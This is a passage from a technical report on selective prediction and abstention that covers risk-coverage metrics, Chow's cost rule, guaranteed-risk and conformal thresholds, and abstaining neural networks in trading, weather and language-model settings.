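AUGRC is the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is a miss and has the stronger signal. It falls whenever the forecaster becomes more accurate or ranks cases better, but AURC does not always do so. Forecaster A scores 0.054 and B scores 0.080, so A is better by this measure.

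For the ten cases, the hit has the stronger signal in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a hit and a miss, and the formula gives 0.12, while the simple average gives 0.14. They differ because the formula measures the area under a curve drawn with straight lines between the points, whereas the simple average treats the curve as a staircase. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) shows that the two results always differ by the error rate divided by 2N, which can be enough to change which of two models looks better.

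AURC varies in the same way. For the ten cases, it is 0.189 by the simple average, but 0.187 by the method in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which joins the points with straight lines and starts at the first case. Different weights from Zhou and colleagues give 0.176. These differences shrink as the number of cases grows, but AURC values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same method.

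Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method with the better AURC was less accurate and worse at ranking its answers. The other method made 446 errors, and the four it was most confident about were enough to give it the worse AURC. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label. A mistyped price in a trading record could distort a forecaster's AURC in the same way.

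But the weight on top-ranked misses is not always a flaw. Someone who acts on only four signals in 20 would be right every time with forecaster B and three times in four with A. The two are equal at five to eleven signals, and A is better from twelve onwards. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend selective risk, rather than any area under a curve, for judging a system at a fixed threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method that leads at coverages of 50–70% but trails at 80% can have the better area and still be the wrong choice at 80%. It therefore makes sense to also report the risk at a few fixed coverages, as *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, does at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

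As calculated here, both areas also give every miss the same weight. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models when some errors are more serious than others, proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves even though one makes more serious mistakes. It also proves that a system can have the better AURC but do worse once errors are weighted by how serious they are. In forecasting, a miss on a day when the price barely moved counts as much as a miss on the day of a crash, unless the loss reflects the size of the move.

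### Where the gap comes from

The excess AURC is the average gap between a forecaster's curve and the ceiling. Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap at any coverage is at most the sum of five terms. The previous section used the first three.

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | How often even the best possible forecaster would miss on the admitted cases | Nothing, with the same inputs |
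| Model error | How far the model falls short of that best possible forecaster | A more capable model or better training |
| Ranking error | The hit rate lost by admitting the wrong cases | A strength score that orders cases better |
| Finite data | Chance variation in a limited test set | More test cases; the term shrinks with the square root of their number |
| Shift and implementation | Conditions that have changed since training, incomplete training, tied scores, a badly estimated threshold | Training for changed conditions, finer scores, more data for setting the threshold |

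The sum is an upper limit on the gap, and the terms can overlap. In the previous section's example of a faulty data feed, with a threshold of 5, the forecaster is right 55% of the time on the 3% of cases it accepts. The ceiling is 100%, so the gap is 45 points. If it could tell which readings were faulty, it could choose a different 3% and be right about 99% of the time, so the ranking error is 44 points. The cases it did accept are close to 50/50, so the irreducible noise term is also about 45 points. Together the two terms are about twice the gap. The list is therefore more useful for finding possible causes than for dividing the gap between them.

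Recalibration does not help with most of these terms, because rescaling the scores does not change the order of the cases, and so does not change the curve. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three neural networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, improved calibration but left the excess AURC largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most, because averaging changes the order of the cases.

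With three or more possible outcomes, temperature scaling can reverse the order of two cases ranked by confidence. In one example from Rabanser and Papernot, the model's confidence is 57.6% in one case and 51.2% in another. Dividing the raw scores by 3 changes these to 41.1% and 42.8%. They argue that such swaps are rare. With two outcomes, swaps are impossible, because the scaling moves all probabilities towards or away from 50% without changing which are closer to it.

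Other kinds of recalibration can reorder forecasts of direction. Suppose a method leans towards "up", and the correction lowers every probability of a rise by ten points. A forecast of 65% becomes 55%, and one of 35% becomes 25%. The two forecasts were equally strong before the correction, but the second is now much stronger. Correcting a lean can therefore improve the curve, unlike correcting general overconfidence.

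Rabanser and Papernot also suggest detecting ranking error by training a second model to predict which forecasts will be wrong. If it predicts errors better than the forecaster's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved.

A model that ranks its forecasts well may stop doing so when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. The further the new images were from the training data, the further the curve fell below its ceiling, because the models were confident about cases they got wrong. A curve measured in calm markets may likewise be a poor guide to performance in volatile ones.

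### Ties, short left ends and unequal coverage

Tied scores make it impossible to hit some coverages exactly. Suppose the ten signals came only as "strong" (cases 1 to 5) or "weak" (cases 6 to 10), and the forecaster wanted 30% coverage. A threshold admits either all five strong cases or none. Taking the first three strong cases in the table would give a selective risk of zero, but this depends only on the order in which someone listed them. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives the average over all possible orders. If b cases with E misses are already in, and the next block has m tied cases with e misses, then after admitting j cases from the block

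expected selective risk = (E + j × e/m) ÷ (b + j).

For three of the five strong cases, this is (0 + 3 × 1/5) ÷ 3, or 20%. Computed this way, the AURC is 0.271 with two levels of strength and 0.189 with the original signals, so rounding loses much of the ranking. But a program that happened to list hits before misses within each block would report 0.149, making the cruder signals look better than the originals. Histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each score with the average for its range, creates such ties. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective forecasting.

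In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) describes how tied scores nearly hid a real result. One preregistered hypothesis was that a small statistical model could pick out a language model's correct answers to maths problems better than a yes-or-no rule that accepted the same number of answers. But the statistical model gave many answers the same score, so its threshold admitted whole blocks of them. On one set of problems, the statistical model accepted 87.3% of answers and the rule accepted 59.3%. The statistical model was right on 88.7% of the answers it accepted, against 87.6% for the rule, a difference small enough to be chance.

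Cochran then rescored the same records, accepting as many answers as the rule did and breaking ties at random. For the main language model, the selective risk was now 1.4 points lower than the rule's on the easier problems and 15.5 points lower on the harder ones, and neither difference was likely to be due to chance. The extra answers in the first comparison had been harder on average, which hid part of the advantage. Cochran chose the tie-breaking method only after finding the problem, which weakens the evidence, though the method did not use information about which answers were right.

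Sometimes ties leave no usable threshold. Jiang and colleagues tried to select the 10% of patients with the highest top score from Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that ranks genes. The whole selection fell inside one block of tied scores, so its accuracy ranged from 0% to 4.3% depending on how they broke the ties. Ranking patients by the gap between the first and second scores, as in Chow's character reader, left the tool's answers unchanged but gave an accuracy of 29.0%, compared with 13.3% for all patients.

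The left end of a curve, where coverage is low, is unstable because it is based on few cases. In the ten-case table, one miss raises the selective risk from 0% to 25%. With 1,000 cases, the point at 1% coverage depends on ten forecasts. One more miss moves that point by ten percentage points, so it needs a confidence interval. On one set of problems, Cochran's yes-or-no rule accepted only 17 of 1,319 answers from a model trained for reasoning, and on another it accepted three of 500. Comparing this model with the other three gave +31.6 points on the first set and −9.0 on the second, and Cochran declined to treat either figure as a measurement. Jiang and colleagues estimated that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 patients with the rarest diseases.

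This instability particularly affects forecasters who act on only a few percent of cases. The part of the curve that matters to them is the least reliable, and the area under the whole curve mostly reflects coverages they will never use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over the relevant range only. Studies that do this should state the range. When Cochran reproduced an earlier study that reported an AURC without giving its range, a simpler score beat that study's rule in seven of eight comparisons over the full curve and in six of eight up to 73.7% coverage.

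Forecasters should be compared at equal coverage. At 80% coverage, a rival that is right 78% of the time is more accurate than the ten-case forecaster, which is right 75% of the time. The rival would look slightly worse if its result were compared with the ten-case forecaster's 80% accuracy at 50% coverage. Using the same threshold for both methods does not ensure equal coverage, because a signal of 0.5 may be common for one and rare for the other.

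Pooling forecasts from several models raises a similar problem, since their scores may be on different scales. The Pap smear study trained and tested its classifier on five different splits of the data and adjusted the confidence scores separately for each. According to the study, the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs. A forecaster who pools share and currency signals from separate models would first have to put them on a common scale. Otherwise, a single threshold might select mostly shares because their signals are larger.

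## Choosing the cut-off

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate and coverage that each cut-off would have given on past cases, but the forecaster still has to pick one. They can base the choice on how bad a wrong forecast is compared with no forecast, on the hit rate they need, or on the number of forecasts they need.

### Starting from costs

Suppose a correct forecast costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the chance of being right is p, issuing the forecast costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining costs d whatever happens. Issuing is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p is no more than d, which gives Chow's rule:

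issue the forecast if p ≥ 1 − d.

If d = 0.2, the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, and the forecaster should make a forecast only when at least 80% sure. With two possible outcomes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the forecaster should never abstain if d is 0.5 or more.

To illustrate the rule, here are the average costs per case when d = 0.2 for the calibrated forecaster with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

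| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Hit rate | Cost of errors | Cost of silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 60% | 85% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 40% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 20% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Raising the cut-off from 80% to 90% improves the hit rate but makes the forecaster worse off, because the loss from making fewer forecasts outweighs the gain from making fewer errors.

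One kind of error is often worse than another. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false flood alarm, 5 for a missed flood and 0.2 for abstaining, and let P be the probability of a flood. Forecasting a flood has an average penalty of 1 − P, which is at most 0.2 when P is 80% or higher. Forecasting no flood has an average penalty of 5P, which is at most 0.2 only when P is 4% or lower. The forecaster should therefore abstain when P is between 4% and 80%, compared with 20% to 80% if both errors had a penalty of 1. The larger penalty for a missed flood changes only the lower cut-off, because only a forecast of no flood can lead to that error.

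A fixed penalty of 0.2 for giving no forecast makes sense if a human forecaster then takes over the case, but not for a flood service with no such backup. People who get no warning suffer the same damage as people who are told there is no danger, so the expected loss from giving no forecast is also 5P. The service should then warn whenever 1 − P is less than 5P, that is, when the chance of a flood is above one in six. If it kept the 80% cut-off to protect its hit rate, it would give no warning of a flood with a 70% chance of happening.

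A trader has a further cost to count. Fees apply to every trade, including the successful ones, and so raise the cut-off.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) turns Chow's rule into a scoring system for AI models that answer factual questions. If the required confidence is 85%, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85, and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 0.85, so answering is better than abstaining only if p is above 85%. The model's total score is positive only if more than 85% of the answers it gives are right.

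Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, whereas a risk-coverage curve needs them only to rank the forecasts correctly. Suppose a wrong forecast counts as a loss of 1 and abstaining as a loss of 0.2. If forecasts made with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, their average loss is 0.3, so the forecaster would do better to abstain. The errors may also differ between outcomes. A method might be overconfident about rises but not about falls, so that no single cut-off suits both. Machine learning studies often recalibrate the probabilities first, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial images, gives each class its own cut-off instead. It shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results with separate cut-offs.

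### Starting from a target hit rate

Many forecasters can't quantify what they lose by withholding a forecast. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. It is hard to quantify the harm from each handover, but easier to specify a tolerable error rate.

The obvious approach is to take the lowest threshold that met the target on past cases. But a forecaster who tries many thresholds will find some that met it by luck, a problem that becomes worse if they tune the threshold on the data they use to report their accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), adds a margin for luck. The forecaster supplies a finished forecasting method, a strength score, past cases that played no part in training, a maximum error rate, and δ, the chance they will accept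 that the guarantee fails. The method returns a threshold and an upper limit on the error rate of the forecasts that pass it. It works as follows:

1. Sort the m past cases by strength and use the strength of the middle case as a trial threshold.
2. Count the cases that pass, n, and the misses among them, e.g. 30 misses in 400 cases.
3. Calculate an upper limit, b, on the true error rate at this threshold.
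4. If b is below the maximum, try a lower threshold, halfway through the weaker cases that remain. Otherwise try a higher one, halfway through the stronger cases.
5. Repeat until the range has shrunk to a single case. Each step halves the range, so this takes k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up.

With e misses among the n cases, the limit b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summing over j from 0 to e,

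where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of e or fewer misses if the true error rate were b. If the true rate were any higher than b, a record this good would have a probability below δ/k. Dividing δ by k is necessary because each step is another chance to be fooled. The chance that at least one of the k limits is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is δ.

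The ten-case table is too small for this method. With δ = 5%, the search takes four steps, each with a 1.25% allowance. It starts at a threshold of 0.5, where one of five forecasts missed and the limit on the error rate is 76%. The search moves up to the three strongest cases. All three were hits, but the limit is 77%, because a forecaster who is usually wrong could get three in a row right. With one case left, the limit is 99%.

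With 1,000 past cases, there are ten steps, each with a 0.5% allowance. If 400 cases pass and 30 of them are misses, the observed error rate is 7.5% and the limit is about 12%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on neural networks that classify photographs, with δ = 0.1%. They chose the threshold on half of each validation set and checked it on the other half. Each half had about 5,000 images for the two CIFAR sets and 25,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

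| Images | Maximum error 2%: coverage | Actual error | Maximum error 5%: coverage | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The error rates on new images stayed below the maximum every time. The loss of coverage was small for CIFAR-10, where the network was already right about 93.5% of the time, and large for the harder datasets.

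SGR makes no assumption about the strength score, because the limit depends only on counts of misses. The guarantee therefore holds even if the score is poor, but coverage is lower, or no threshold meets the target.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, offers a different kind of guarantee. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when to abstain on questions with two possible outcomes. For each new case, the method tries "up" and "down" in turn and calculates how strange the case would look with that outcome compared with past cases. It rejects an outcome if the case would then rank among the strangest fraction ε, say 10%. The forecaster issues a forecast only if exactly one outcome remains. If both remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither does, it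 is unlike the past cases.

The surviving outcomes include the true one with probability 1 − ε, but this is not the hit rate of the issued forecasts. Keeping both outcomes can never be wrong, and keeping neither always is, so

error rate of issued forecasts = (ε − share of cases with no surviving outcome) ÷ coverage.

If ε is 10%, no outcome survives in 2% of cases, and coverage is 50%, then 16% of the issued forecasts are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier studies had used several different formulas for this error rate, and that their own formula needs an extra margin when past cases are limited.

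Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea from right-or-wrong sets to other losses. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never increase when the threshold goes up. Given n past cases and a target α, the forecaster picks the lowest threshold for which

(n × average loss + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The formula uses the worst possible loss for the next case. This keeps the expected loss on that case within the target, α, if the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases.

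For directional forecasts, a suitable loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit or an abstention. Raising the threshold can remove misses but never add any. In the ten-case table with α = 20%, the condition becomes (misses + 1) ÷ 11 ≤ 20%, which allows one miss. The lowest threshold that satisfies it keeps signals stronger than 0.3, which gives six forecasts, five of them right.

This limits the generalized risk from the previous section, which is the chance that the next case gets a wrong forecast, but not the error rate among issued forecasts. At 60% coverage and a generalized risk of 20%, one in three issued forecasts could be wrong.

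The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible sets of past cases. In one test, the aim was to miss no more than 10% of the polyp area in gut images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a large share of the splits must have gone over 10%. SGR instead limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is too high.

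Conformal risk control can't simply use the selective error rate as its loss, because raising the threshold can increase that rate. In the ten-case table, the error rate rises from 16.7% to 20% and then 25% as coverage falls from 60% to 40%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses can rise this way, the method may miss its target by almost any amount up to the maximum loss. They suggest replacing each case's loss with the largest loss it would have at any higher threshold.

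That repair is useless for the selective error rate. To keep that rate at or below 20%, a forecaster could score each issued miss as +0.8, each issued hit as −0.2 and each abstention as 0, and require an average of zero or less. Four hits then offset one miss. But every hit becomes an abstention at a high enough threshold, so the repair changes its score from −0.2 to 0. Nothing then offsets the misses, and the forecaster can meet the requirement only by never issuing a forecast.

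Two papers from 2026 explore better repairs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* compares adjusting each case's loss, as above, with adjusting the average loss. Adjusting the average is less wasteful, but its guarantee holds only as the number of past cases approaches infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* derives a limit that holds for any bounded loss if the forecaster chooses from a finite list of thresholds. The derivation adds up the chances that each bad threshold looks acceptable on the past cases, much as SGR does for its steps, and the limit is somewhat above the target.

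A guarantee for all cases together can also hold while one group does badly. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions. They call their starting point conformal risk control, but it uses a binomial limit like SGR's. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, a single threshold let a group's error rate exceed the limit in up to 47% of trials.

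Salem and colleagues instead set thresholds for all questions, for broad groups and for narrower ones, and divided δ among them. Their method assigns each question to the narrowest group that has a valid threshold the question passes. On a set of school science questions, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 points. On a harder set, those models either abstained on every question or still exceeded the limit slightly.

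Small groups are the main obstacle. Certifying an error rate below 10% with a 1% chance of failure takes 44 forecasts in each group, even if all of them are correct. To save data, the main version of Salem and colleagues' method reuses the same past cases for several groups, which weakens the formal guarantee. They estimate the effect at under one percentage point on average, but up to about 34 points in the worst case on the science questions.

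### Starting from a quota

Sometimes the number of forecasts is limited. An inspection team may have time for 50 cases a day, or a newsletter may have space for four predictions a week. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that in 1957 Chow worked out the best rule for a limit on abstentions, alongside the rule based on cost.

The forecaster uses a strength score to rank the cases by expected loss, then accepts those with the lowest expected loss until the quota is full. This sets the threshold, but the hit rate depends on how the accepted cases turn out. If several cases tie at the threshold, the forecaster accepts each with the probability that fills the quota on average. For example, if five of ten cases are rated "strong" and the quota is 30%, the forecaster accepts each strong case with a probability of 60%.

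*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that costs, target error rates and quotas all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts every case with an expected loss below some cut-off. For the forecaster with evenly spread probabilities, a silence cost of 0.2, a target hit rate of 90% and a quota of 40% all give a minimum confidence of 80%. Under the 90% target, the weakest accepted forecast has only an 80% chance of being right, but stronger forecasts raise the average to 90%.

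The three approaches give different results when the cases change. If next year's probabilities are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the cost rule and the 90% target will produce no forecasts, while the quota will still produce forecasts for 40% of cases, about 66% of which will be right.

### When the future differs from the past

Conformal guarantees assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the past and future cases is equally probable. SGR makes the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from the same source. Forecasts over time often break both assumptions because conditions change, as when markets move between calm and turbulent periods or the climate warms.

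In the normal model from earlier, suppose the correlation between signal and outcome is 0.5 when the forecaster sets a threshold that admits the strongest tenth of signals. The hit rate is then about 88%. If the correlation later falls to 0.1, the hit rate on the same tenth falls to about 58%. The spread of the signals doesn't change, so the forecaster won't notice the drop until enough outcomes arrive.

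In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods of producing prediction intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes, using seven engineering data sets. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of outcomes on every set. Under the most severe shifts, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, intervals from the 11 methods that always gave one contained only 40% to 75% of outcomes on average. Tuning the methods on past data did not help predict which would do better under these shifts.

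The twelfth method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and abstains when too few do. Its intervals contained close to 95% of outcomes on most of the cases it answered, but under severe shifts it abstained on 85% of them. On the concrete data, the few intervals it gave contained only 67% of outcomes. It also can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, the kind of change in the example with the falling correlation.

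A common remedy is rolling recalibration, which means regularly resetting the threshold on recent cases. Chalkidis and Savani (2021), in *Trading via Selective Classification*, used a version of it to predict whether the prices of five metals futures would rise or fall over the next half hour. They trained on the first six months of data, tuned on the next two, and tested on the six after that. They then repeated this on later data, up to 2019, with a longer training period each time. Their classifiers used SGR, with δ = 0.1%, to decide when to abstain, and were more accurate than versions that always made a prediction. SGR's formal guarantee does not apply here because successive price moves are not independent draws from the same distribution, so the evidence for the method is its measured accuracy.

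Rolling recalibration over a short window gives a weak guarantee because the window contains few cases. Two months of half-hourly data, for example, is about 2,000 cases per market. If a threshold admits 200 of them and 60% are right, SGR with δ = 0.1% guarantees a hit rate of only about 47%, worse than a coin toss. A longer window gives a tighter guarantee but includes older conditions.

The threshold also lags behind sudden changes. In the example with the falling correlation, a 60-day window that starts 50 days before the change has a hit rate of about 83%, although the current rate is 58%. The lag is longer for forecasts of distant outcomes, because forecasters can only recalibrate on cases whose outcomes they know. A forecaster who sets a separate threshold for each horizon will therefore have the most outdated one at the longest horizon.

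### Building the price of silence into training

So far the forecasting method was finished before anyone chose a threshold. A model can also learn from the start that abstaining is an option. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat each prediction as a bet. For a question with m possible answers, the model divides a stake of 1 among the answers and an extra "abstain" outcome. Money on the right answer pays o times the amount, money on "abstain" comes back unchanged, and the rest is lost. Training minimizes

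loss = −log(o × stake on the right answer + stake on "abstain").

The payoff o has to be between 1 and m. Below 1, even a correct bet loses money, so the model should always abstain. Above m, spreading the stake evenly over all m answers guarantees a profit, so it should never abstain.

For a forecast of "up" or "down", the best fraction of the stake to bet on the likelier outcome, which has probability p, is (p × o − 1) ÷ (o − 1), or zero if that is negative. With o = 1.25, the best bet is nothing at p = 80%, half the stake at 90% and all of it at 100%. Betting is worthwhile only when p is above 1/o, so choosing o is the same as choosing d in Chow's rule, with d = 1 − 1/o.

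After training, the forecaster still sets a threshold, but now it applies to the stake the model puts on "abstain". Moving the threshold can give any coverage without retraining. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' best model was wrong on 0.66% of images at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its confidence. Part of that gain came from better overall accuracy, since the error rates at full coverage were 6.12% and 6.79%. At 70% coverage the error rates were practically equal, at 0.43% and 0.42%.

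Setting o too low can also stop a model from learning, because it makes abstaining too attractive. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the network abstained on everything when o was below 6.3, probably because its early guesses were too poor to be worth betting on. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training it normally for the first 100 passes through the data. The best model used o = 2.2.

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a reward. They base the reward on the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). During training, they pool 1,536 answers and rank them by the model's stated confidence. Each answer gets the AURC weight for its rank, so the most confident answers count most. The reward is this weight if the answer is correct and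 minus this weight if it is wrong.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on questions that require combining several facts. Its AURC on similar questions was 0.44, compared with 0.51 after training that rewards calibration and 0.56 after training that rewards only correct answers. At 10% coverage, its accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 53.5% for the model trained for calibration and 45.5% for the one trained only for correct answers. It was much less well calibrated than the model trained for calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 24 points instead of 5. It also had a better AURC on other types of question, but by a smaller margin.

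Luo and colleagues also set a target of 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, choosing thresholds on 1,272 questions and testing on 1,273 others. Their model reached 78.9% accuracy at 3.0% coverage, while the model trained for calibration reached 72.2% at 1.4%. That is about 30 right out of 38 and 13 out of 18, far too few questions to tell the models apart. The researchers also chose the thresholds without allowing for chance, and 30 out of 38 would not be enough for SGR to certify 75% accuracy.

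*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains for a target error rate instead of the whole curve. At each stage, it finds the confidence threshold that gives the most coverage on the model's current answers while keeping the error rate within the target. It then rewards the model for stating confidence above that threshold when it is right and below it when it is wrong. Training with several targets is meant to keep the confidence scores useful for users who tolerate different error rates.

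Training a model to abstain is worthwhile only if it beats a simple threshold on an ordinary model's confidence. A model trained this way typically has a single level of coverage, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the two methods at that level.

Terven and colleagues compared both approaches on Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family. Reinforcement learning with their scoring system gave no consistent improvement over the same training with fixed penalties or other variations. Training a separate copy of the model to judge whether each answer was right, without changing the answers, did help. On a set of trivia questions, this judge raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a baseline that applied a threshold to the original model's own judgement of its answers. These figures are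 averages over required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. On a second set of questions, with the same calibration, the judge still beat the baseline but scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have been better.

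## Weather and time-series models that predict their own reliability

Forecasts of opportunity, described earlier, depend on favourable states of the ocean and atmosphere such as El Niño. To benefit from such a state, a forecaster has to recognise it before issuing the forecast.

Weather services can look for more predictable conditions by running a physical model many times from slightly different starting points. If the runs stay close together, the forecast is probably more reliable. Neural networks added another approach around 2020, because a network that chooses between categories also gives a probability for each one. Barnes and Barnes describe how Mayer and Barnes, and separately Barnes and colleagues, treated a network's highest-probability forecasts as forecasts of opportunity.

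### Seattle temperatures three months ahead

Barnes and colleagues built a network that predicts whether the temperature near Seattle will be above or below normal three months ahead. Its input is a world map of one month's sea-surface temperatures, measured as differences from the 1980–2009 average with the long-term warming trend removed. The map has 4,050 points, and the network has only two layers of eight units. They trained it on the 672 months from 1950 to 2005 and tested it on the 168 months from 2006 to 2019.

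Its hit rate was 62% on all test months, only 63% on the most confident half, and 82% on the most confident tenth. Converting these figures to approximate counts also gives the hit rates for the months between these cutoffs.

| Test months, by confidence | Months | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident tenth | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| Rest of the most confident half | 67 | 39 | 58% |
| Least confident half | 84 | 51 | 61% |
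| All | 168 | 104 | 62% |

The whole gain comes from 17 months. For the other 151, higher confidence did not mean a higher hit rate, and a threshold set at 50% coverage would have discarded half the forecasts to gain one percentage point of accuracy. This pattern fits the idea of forecasts of opportunity, in which a few months are predictable and the rest are not. But 17 months is a small sample, and a forecaster with a 62% chance of being right in each month would get at least 14 of the 17 right about 6% of the time. The months are probably not independent either, because sea temperatures change slowly and a single El Niño can last several months.

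Barnes and colleagues also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a prediction to map which parts of the input contributed most to it. They averaged the maps over the 63 correct predictions in the most confident tenth of all months, including the training years. The tropical Pacific region where El Niño occurs stood out, which suggests that the confidence reflects a known physical cause. Some individual forecasts relied on other areas, such as a small patch of the eastern Pacific further north.

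Across all 840 months, the network was right on 63 of its 84 most confident predictions, or about 75%. Networks usually do at least as well on their training data as on new data, so the 82% in the test years was probably a little lucky.

### Networks that learn to abstain

The Seattle network gave every month equal weight during training, including the unpredictable ones, and the threshold was applied afterwards. *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems* (Barnes and Barnes, 2021) introduces the controlled abstention network, which gives less weight during training to cases it identifies as unpredictable.

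The network forecasts a quantity, such as a temperature, and produces two numbers for each case: the forecast μ, and its uncertainty σ, the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on μ. The usual way to train such a network is to minimize −log p, where p is the height of the curve at the actual outcome y. Apart from a constant,

−log p = log σ + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²).

A large σ reduces the penalty for a big error, but it adds to the loss in every case through log σ. The network therefore minimizes its loss when σ matches the typical size of its errors. After training, the forecaster can abstain on the cases with the largest σ. Barnes and Barnes use this simple method as their baseline.

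The controlled network starts with the same loss for a warm-up period and then switches to

loss = −q × log p − α × log q,

where q is (κ/σ)² or 1, whichever is smaller, and κ is the 90th percentile of σ at the end of the warm-up. If the network raises σ to twice κ for some case, q falls to a quarter, and the forecast for that case counts only a quarter as much in training. The second term is the price of ignoring it. With α = 0.1, the price is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

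The network abstains when σ is above a cut-off. For a target of 30% coverage, the cut-off is fixed at the 30th percentile of σ at the end of the warm-up. A controller keeps the abstention rate near 70% by raising α when the network abstains too often and lowering it when the network abstains too rarely. The controller bases each adjustment on 192 training cases, because smaller groups made it unstable. At a 90% abstention rate, a batch of 32 cases would contain only about three forecasts.

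Barnes and Barnes tested the method on artificial data so that they knew which cases were predictable. They generated sea-temperature maps with realistic patterns and calculated an outcome from each map. They kept the outcomes for the 29% of cases with a strong El Niño and shuffled the rest, so that those maps gave no information about the outcome. They trained on 8,000 cases, tested on 5,000, and repeated the training from 20 starting points.

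The best networks with the controller had lower errors than the best baseline networks at every coverage target. The advantage was largest below 30% coverage, where only predictable cases should remain. In a separate run, Barnes and Barnes kept α at 0.1 and did not set a target abstention rate. The network made predictions for about 24% of cases, close to the 29% that were predictable, though it must have abstained on at least a sixth of the predictable cases.

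In another test, they corrupted 30% of the maps by replacing some of the values with a fixed wrong number, much like the faulty data feed described earlier in this report. With α at 0.05, the network settled at 70% coverage, which matches the share of uncorrupted maps.

These results show that a network can find the predictable share, but only with a suitable α. Barnes and Barnes used different values in the two tests and knew the right answer in both, whereas a forecaster with real data does not. Real weather also lacks a clean division between predictable cases and pure noise. When they added a standard technique against overfitting, the baseline came closer to the controlled network, which kept a clear lead only at the lowest coverages.

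In the companion paper on classification, Barnes and Barnes used an extra output for "abstain" and the loss

−log(p_right + p_abstain) − α × log(1 − p_abstain),

where p_right is the probability given to the correct category. The first term rewards the network for not being wrong. Without the second term, the network could reach a loss of zero by always abstaining. On three artificial data sets with ten categories, the best of 50 controlled networks beat the best of 50 ordinary ones by up to 4.5 percentage points at the same coverage.

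In the classification version of the El Niño test, this gain came from more accurate predictions, not better abstention. At a given coverage, both kinds of network kept about the same share of predictable cases, but the controlled network was right more often on those it kept. It had learned the underlying relationship better because noise had less influence on its training. In another test, where two of the ten categories had random labels, the controlled network was better both at finding the predictable cases and at forecasting them.

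### Switching forecasts instead of abstaining

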